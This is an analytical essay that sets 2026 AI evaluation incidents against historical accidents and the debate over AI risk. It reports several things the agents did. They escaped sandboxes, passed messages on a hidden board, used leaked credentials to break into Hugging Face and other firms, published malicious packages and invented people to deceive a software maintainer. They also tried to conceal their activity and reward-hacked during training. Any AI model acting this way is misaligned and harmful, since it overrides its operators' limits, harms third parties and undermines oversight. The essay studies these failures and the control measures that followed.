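After a trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes killed a man in January 2016, chemists outside the company, Bial, did not at first know for certain which molecule he had taken. Within a week of his death, the French medicines agency published the trial protocol, which identified the compound. Bial regarded the animal results and the volunteers' individual data as confidential, but researchers wanted them because other companies were testing drugs that blocked the same enzyme, and regulators had halted some of those trials.

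Publishing everything might have shortened those delays, but it would not have immediately explained the death. The French expert committee had access to Bial's file and still could not establish how the drug caused the harm.

The girl's death in the Shanghai gene-editing trial stayed hidden for more than a year, and in that time Capsida treated the child who died in its own trial. Capsida's scientists could not consider the Shanghai results because nobody had published them. The two treatments differed, so nobody can say whether the results would have changed Capsida's plans.

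### The accidents missing from the count

Hidden accidents distort any estimate based on open records. The catalogue by McLaughlin and colleagues gives a rough measure of this distortion because it now includes accidents that the Soviet Union concealed. By 1990 there had been 20 accidental chain reactions in plants that process nuclear material, which had killed seven people. Twelve of the accidents and five of the deaths were Soviet, and they entered the international record only after the exchanges of the early 1990s. A researcher relying on the open record in 1990 would have counted eight accidents and two deaths. Seven of those eight accidents were American, so the United States looked more dangerous than the Soviet Union, which had hidden its accidents. The researcher would also have missed the two deaths in the 1971 experiment at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow.

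Openness might have prevented some of these accidents, but knowledge alone was not enough. Seven of the twelve Soviet processing accidents happened between 1953 and 1968 at one complex, Mayak, where managers could have known about the earlier ones. American plants had already had accidents with uranium solutions before 1964, when a worker at Wood River Junction caused another by pouring uranium solution into a wide tank.

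If people report only a fraction *r* of accidents, the true number is the reported number divided by *r*. For processing plants in 1990, *r* was 8/20, or 0.4, so the true number was two and a half times the reported one. The 3/*n* rule needs the same correction. When nobody reports an accident in *n* trials, the upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/(*rn*), or 7.5/*n* when *r* is 0.4. Researchers usually learn *r* only after somebody opens the archives, and they can infer little about drug companies or AI developers from the value for Soviet plants.

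The missing accidents probably also bias comparisons between development and routine use, because open records are likely to miss a larger share of deaths in development than in routine use. Airlines can rarely hide a crash that kills passengers, but when a prototype missile explodes at a closed site, the government can order the witnesses to keep quiet. The R-16 explosion alone killed more than seven times as many people as all the known accidents in critical experiments and small reactors, and no official count included it for 29 years.

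## AI systems that acted outside their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, often by writing and running its own code. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, and it was not involved in the test. The intrusion had ended eight days earlier, so the public learned of it far sooner than it learned of the Soviet missile explosion of 1960. Within two weeks Anthropic, a rival AI company, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported incidents in their own tests. Nearly all the evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests.

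### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep each agent away from the internet and from other agents. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The prototype drove most of the activity.

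The first signs appeared in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. Some agents received tasks they could not complete without files from the internet. On 12 May one of them left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually began using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time.

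On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

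On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and it shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, two weeks after the alert that staff had judged no reason to stop.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. However, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way quickly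 joined in.

Impossible tasks seem to have been the main trigger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI (2026) first described the models as trying to steal the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the answers they needed, but they had inferred from a published description of the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

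Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. One paused over this, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. A few left the message board without joining, and some objected to particular tactics. Training may have encouraged the rest. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents tampered with their environment increasingly often. One received a high reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate.

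### Who noticed, and what the agents damaged

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous AI agents but does not identify their owner. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert because agents were also breaking into OpenAI's internal network. Responders connected the two events on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face might have made the connection by itself, because its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems.

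OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and data it hosts. The agents also used accounts on four other services and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster. They could read 956 secrets stored there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

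During the cleanup, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters, a safeguard missing from the test, blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers.

### Anthropic's search

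OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July staff began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and by the next day had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with access.

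In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The July disclosure mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

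Anthropic was at first somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped its attack. Staff later restarted the model from points in the same run, a method called resampling, and it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

The first search also missed an incident from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while preparing records for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar had already criticised the company for missing an April incident for about three months, and the January incident went unnoticed for longer. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either.

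### AISI and the other testers

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they could act outside the test without breaking containment. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test of seven models and stopped the runs within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

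Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts at the challenge, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. The remaining five models made 44 attempts without such an incident. By the 3/*n* rule, their true incident rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. This estimate is rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

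AISI's rate was about one run in 12, far higher than the six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) that Anthropic first reported. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI repeated one difficult challenge with the internet open, and in some runs a faulty prompt made success appear impossible within the rules. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test, and most of those runs probably offered much less reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

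Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular uncovered a second OpenAI incident, in which models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards. Almost the same mistake led Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a real company. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests before release.

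| Tester | Models involved | Internet access | Harm to outsiders | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | research prototype, GPT-5.6 Sol | blocked, but agents got around the controls | 41 Hugging Face servers and several accounts | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic with Irregular | four Claude models | open by mistake | three organisations, plus outside systems in January | Anthropic, in later reviews |
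| AISI | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | open on purpose | none found | AISI |
| OpenAI with Irregular | OpenAI models | open by mistake | one website | Irregular |

### Agents under test and agents at work

All the agents described in detail were in training or under evaluation, so these failures occurred before deployment, or at least outside it. AISI tested some models with misuse filters switched off, a configuration that was not on sale. The AISI incident therefore belongs to the test phase, even if customers could already use the same model with the filters on.

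The companies watched their internal deployments more closely than their tests. OpenAI's automated monitors read the written reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used, but not that of the agents in the ExploitGym runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Like the NASA officials who did not rate the Apollo 1 rehearsal as hazardous, the companies gave their tests less protection than the conditions required.

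The testers removed safeguards because filters that block hacking would have hidden how well a model can hack. But the safeguards had also restrained the models' behaviour. OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software its customers use, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold.

### Ordinary security failures or a problem with the models

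SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons of these incidents are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs untrusted code and closely monitoring login credentials. In its view, the only new elements were the speed and independence of the attacker, an AI model.

Much of the evidence fits this reading. Many of OpenAI's test agents shared one set of credentials, and staff let a run continue after an alert. Claude got into real companies' systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend.

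Anthropic withdrew that judgement after studying the records further. The judgement had relied on Claude's own statements that it was in a simulation. To test those statements, staff resampled the Mythos 5 run with evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw pieces of the evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incident partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing its task.

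Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

AISI's case is the critics' best evidence because no barrier failed. The agents had permission to use the internet and used it to deceive people. One weakness in this evidence is that AISI had not instructed the agents to avoid deception, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary.

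Anthropic also produced the behaviour on purpose, much as the BORAX-I team deliberately destroyed a reactor. Staff trained a model on 80 flawed training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to such behaviour, but it doesn't show that rewarding cheating caused the real incidents. In the experiment, another language model simulated the computer systems, and the training mix contained far more flawed tasks than usual.

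The two explanations are compatible. Training affects how often a model attempts something harmful, and security determines whether the attempt reaches anyone outside. In Anthropic's tests, closing the outside connection would have been enough. At OpenAI, the connection was supposed to be closed, but the agents got through by finding weaknesses that nobody had known about. Better isolation would have helped there too, but it could not have been enough on its own.

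### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the prototype. It also paused part of the training of its newest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use software tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

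Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and paused riskier training tasks for several weeks. When it resumed testing, it had added a monitor that can block an action before the model carries it out. Testers outside the company must now:

- keep evaluations off the internet by default and check the isolation before each one
- confirm that every task has a solution
- state the limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", instead of as facts about the test
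- monitor each run as it happens

AISI is adding similar monitoring and finer control over internet access, which testers will now have to justify each time.

These controls address what went wrong, but the companies have tested them mostly on incidents they already understood. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved its methods with hindsight. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that they were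 in a simulation.

### Evidence from the companies themselves

The METR and Redwood investigation is the most independent account of the Hugging Face attack, but its scope was limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. This excluded the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's network and the company's response. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' runs. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of the 27 June decision, perhaps the most important human error in the case, rests on OpenAI's word.

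A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week METR investigation with wide access to records and employees.

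Companies may also have reasons to publicise their models' abilities. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's July disclosure publicity first and an admission second. It is harder to call the August report mainly publicity, because it includes the missed alert and came out in the same week that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

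The number of incidents is also uncertain. Companies can report only what they find, and Anthropic did not search its records until OpenAI had published. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and missed the January case. A developer that has never looked would have nothing to report, so its record would look safer than Anthropic's.

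## Where AI failures are likely to appear first

The AI incidents of 2026 happened during training and evaluation, which is some evidence against the view that harm will come mainly from deployment. OpenAI's staff also saw signs of trouble weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which weakens the case that the decisive failure will come without useful warning.

### Learning from ordinary use

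Narayanan and Kapoor base the deployment-feedback view on how organisations adopt technology. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system has to perform reliably on less important work before anyone gives it consequential work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that misread instructions this badly would therefore fail early, on work where failure does little harm.

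Some faults appear only in use. The software company Epic found its tool for predicting sepsis accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it identified in testing were ones doctors already suspected.

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be outside the model, in the systems that an attack would have to get through. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters protect people better than training the model to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect stronger infrastructure to help when a model acts against its developer's intentions. They regard deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in tests and badly once it has power, as an engineering problem that developers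 can study by examining the model's internal workings.

One analysis of AI accidents compares AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, though it leaves out military AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, where the harm from poor safety was local. The comparison depends on harm staying local, but in July 2026 a test by OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*.

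OpenAI makes a related argument for releasing its systems in steps, which it calls iterative deployment. Each release gives people and institutions time to adapt, and the company learns from real use where its safeguards fail before it releases something stronger. The policy also allows it to hold a model back. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after internal tests pointed to "critical" hacking abilities.

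Releasing models in steps protects people only from models meant for customers. The prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack was not meant for customers, so a small early release could not have revealed this failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed part of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

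Narayanan and Kapoor still defend what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were poor at hiding their traces. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend spending more on control, which restricts from outside what a system can do, than on alignment, which changes the system itself. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack but will not be enough for stronger agents without more research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's earlier reply to the original essay, disputed that control could be sufficient without alignment.

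### A first attempt that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that building a superhuman AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky explained in 2026 why he does not expect trial and error to prevent this. People can learn only from experiments they survive, and those experiments use systems that could not have killed everyone. At some point developers will run a system that could. It will differ from every earlier system in at least one important way, because it could succeed if it turned against people. If the developers' methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct them.

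He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. A thief who thinks ahead will repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

His main examples come from spaceflight. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had tested the probe on Earth and understood the physics, but they had never reproduced the conditions of that flight. The other example is Viking 1, a lander that could receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, which left them unable to send a correction.

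Objections to earlier versions of this argument mostly hold that people will have chances to practice. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects people to learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and minor failures. Sam Marks, another researcher, thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that developers might catch a system attempting to seize power and study what went wrong. An AI that tried to take control could also fail on its own first attempt and reveal itself, although people might not respond with lasting precautions.

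Yudkowsky does not deny that earlier systems teach useful lessons, but he claims the lessons will not be enough. NASA had learned from previous probes and still lost Mars Observer. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well the lessons of weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Yudkowsky about whether there is a capability threshold. Their *At a glance* lists several essays as most important, and one of them argues that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts. Yudkowsky's argument depends on such a level, at least for the power to kill everyone.

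Approaching a threshold in small steps is safe only if someone knows roughly where it lies. Enrico Fermi knew this at Chicago Pile-1, but the SPERT-I team did not. AI developers can measure how their models' abilities grow, but they have no comparable theory to predict when a model would become able to escape correction.

### Power and spread during a test

AI's closest parallel among older technologies depends partly on how much harm AI can do in a test, how far that harm can spread, whether warnings come early, and whether other developers hear about them. The table compares five cases on these points.

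| Case | Full destructive power in the test | Could spread by itself | Earlier warning | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | yes | no | most fallout from the 1952 test unaccounted for | extent of fallout after eleven months |
| SL-1, 1961 | yes, but a small reactor | no | sticking control rods | within months |
| Influenza, 1977 | yes | yes | none known | origin still uncertain |
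| TGN1412, 2006 | no, six men took the drug | no | weak reaction in monkeys | within months |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | full abilities, but limited access | agents shared methods and credentials | from May | July and August |

A first drug trial limits the harm to a few volunteers. An AI evaluation is more like a bomb test in that it gives the model its full abilities and may remove the safeguards that restrain them. There were also many agents, about 1,200 of which shared one message board.

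But a model can be capable without having much power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. A model on an isolated computer has very little power. This is the best reason to expect testing to be safer than deployment, but it holds only while the model stays isolated. OpenAI's agents used their abilities to gain access they were not supposed to have during the test.

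Deployment also creates dangers that cannot arise in a test. An agent in an evaluation does not run a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and people do not yet depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere. The deployment-feedback view still seems right for failures that require people's trust or permission. Hacking requires neither, which may be why the first serious incidents came from cybersecurity tests.

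The ability to spread matters more than the size of the first release. As far as published accounts show, the models in the 2026 incidents kept running on computers their developers controlled, so the developers could end an attack by stopping the agents. A large model is also harder to copy unnoticed than a small worm, because it needs specialised computers.

The agents' software was not confined in the same way. Fifteen real systems installed a malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 within about an hour. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, researchers say that OpenAI's agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, where programmers share code. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached the site but called their actions benign.

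In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor classed the possibility of an agent escaping and copying itself as a speculative risk. A year later they called the Morris worm of 1988 a good analogy for what might be about to happen in cybersecurity. They conceded a good deal by choosing that analogy, because Robert Morris had no way to call his program back. If a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, its developer would lose the simplest means of correction, much as the Viking engineers did.

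### Warnings that stayed inside the company

The trouble at OpenAI began well before the attack. Willison (2026) concludes that the model was still being trained when the problems started, because the company's timeline begins with the start of a training run on 7 May. The New Indian Express reports that agents in that run gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and that staff noticed only when the agents crashed a server. OpenAI gives a less flattering account in one way, saying that staff knew of some problems in late May and received an alert on 27 June.

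By that account, staff had three chances to understand what was happening before the attack: the May discovery, the June alert and the July crash. If each warning independently has a chance *q* of leading to an effective response, the chance that at least one of *k* warnings does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If *q* is one half, the chance that at least one of three warnings works is about 88 per cent.

The responses were probably not independent. The leaders who handled the July crash had not understood that the agents were communicating, and this may have weakened the earlier responses too. A hundred small failures would teach a company little if its staff misread all of them for the same reason. The operators of the Sodium Reactor Experiment made this kind of mistake when they restarted their reactor without finding out why its power had risen.

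Outsiders might have read the signs correctly. Security specialists told Axios that it was not new for agents to leave their test environments. They were surprised that AI companies were only just encountering this and could not see it as it happened.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts that there will be another warning as clear. She wrote that future groups of agents could cover their tracks better and that companies could play down the problem. This seriously challenges the continuity hypothesis, which assumes that agents will misbehave visibly before they can hide it. The July evidence is mixed, because agents were already trying to hide their activity but investigators could still reconstruct much of it. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some agents explored ways to conceal what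 they were doing. The New Indian Express adds that agents later obtained login credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

Other developers learned of the attack quickly by historical standards. The Soviet Union, by comparison, hid its 1960 launch-pad disaster for 29 years. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* notes that Hugging Face reported the break-in the week before OpenAI took responsibility for it. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement.

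But this process started only after an intrusion at another company. Developers elsewhere did not hear of the May and June warnings in time to check whether their own agents were passing messages through shared software. In September, Google announced that its models had hacked three companies' systems in May (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

OpenAI has since announced a system for disclosing such incidents, along with six more cases. The Hindustan Times goes further in its editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*, calling for legal deadlines and disclosure of serious near misses. Nvidia, the chip company, has launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, which Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* describes mainly as lobbying for freely available models. Near-miss reports would do more to settle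 the dispute, because they would show how often agents misbehave without affecting anyone.

### Counts and investigations disagree

Counts of all tests show much less danger in first tests than accident investigations do, because boards of inquiry meet only after disasters. None of the 11,028 healthy volunteers in Pfizer's early trials died, and although many new rockets failed on their first flights, those failures seldom hurt anyone.

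The counts weaken any general claim that first attempts are catastrophic, but not the narrower claim that one kind of first attempt could be, because they describe only the systems counted. Anthropic found serious incidents in six of 141,006 evaluation runs and no catastrophe. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of catastrophes could still be as high as about one in 47,000 runs, or about three in another batch of the same size. This limit applies only to the models Anthropic tested, while the first-attempt view concerns a later, more capable model that has not been tried. Laplace's rule does not help either, since the probability of one half it assigns to an untried system reflects only ignorance of that system.

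The investigations show that a test can remove protections that everyone had come to rely on, as happened at the Westinghouse reactor and again at OpenAI. Developers can look for this problem before they run a test, even without knowing how often tests end badly.

### Gradual failure before release

The evidence from 2026 also supports a third reading, that failures surface gradually but during development. At OpenAI, they escalated from a note between agents to unauthorised internet access, a crashed server, and finally an attack on another company. Small failures came first, as supporters of the deployment-feedback view predicted, but they occurred in training and evaluation, where those supporters had not been looking.

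On this reading, a company that monitors its products more closely than its experiments has its priorities wrong. It would learn most from monitoring training runs, investigating odd behaviour before resuming a run, and treating evaluations with reduced safeguards as the most hazardous use of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor's revised position is similar, since they now want standards for how AI companies organise their safety work.

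This evidence is limited. The incidents happened within one year, mostly in tests of hacking, and companies found them because they went looking after one had become public. Failures such as the sepsis tool's still appear in use. As developers improve the isolation of systems in training, they may also find fewer problems there, which would leave a larger share of failures to appear in deployment.

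People cannot always correct a gradual failure. OpenAI repaired its systems and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the end of the next day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, an interview on the loss of control over AI, includes a warning that the most dangerous outcome would be to lose control so slowly that nobody notices in time. The SPERT-I explosion showed that a series of mild events can also end in a severe one, with no events of intermediate severity.

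### What past accidents cannot test

No past accident was irreversible for humanity, so the record contains no example of the event that most concerns the first-attempt view. Because the record could not contain one, past survival is weak evidence against such an event, just as it was weak evidence that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

Estimates of the probability also lack past cases to draw on. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. A critic in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists defer to such claims because the people making them build the technology. Hubinger may be right, but his figure is not based on an accident rate.

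Unlike plutonium, AI models can behave differently depending on whether they think they are being tested. Anthropic's research model, for example, stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. A model's behaviour in a test may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even when the test copies the real conditions well. Reactor designs also stayed in service for decades, so engineers could apply the lessons of an accident to the same design, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months.

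People disagree about how much these differences matter. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing defenders of new technology, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. In *ai is not normal technology*, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor accepts that they may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI could change human life more than any earlier technology. History seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor most strongly on how fast organisations adopt a tool, and much less on what the tool will eventually be able to do or whether it could do catastrophic damage before anyone adopts it.

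Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk might be zero, and they think research could resolve the uncertainty. They compare the risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers resolved that uncertainty by measuring the asteroid's orbit more precisely.

AI researchers can test whether lessons from one model carry over to more capable ones, which is where the two views differ most. They could correct a fault in one model, predict how the next, more capable model will behave in the same situation, and then check. Anthropic made a small start with its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which two newer models took the harmful action about 30 per cent of the time instead of 80. A long run of accurate predictions would support the expectation that lessons carry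 over, while failures that grew with capability would support Yudkowsky's view. Neither result could show what would happen with a system able to defeat every attempt to correct it.
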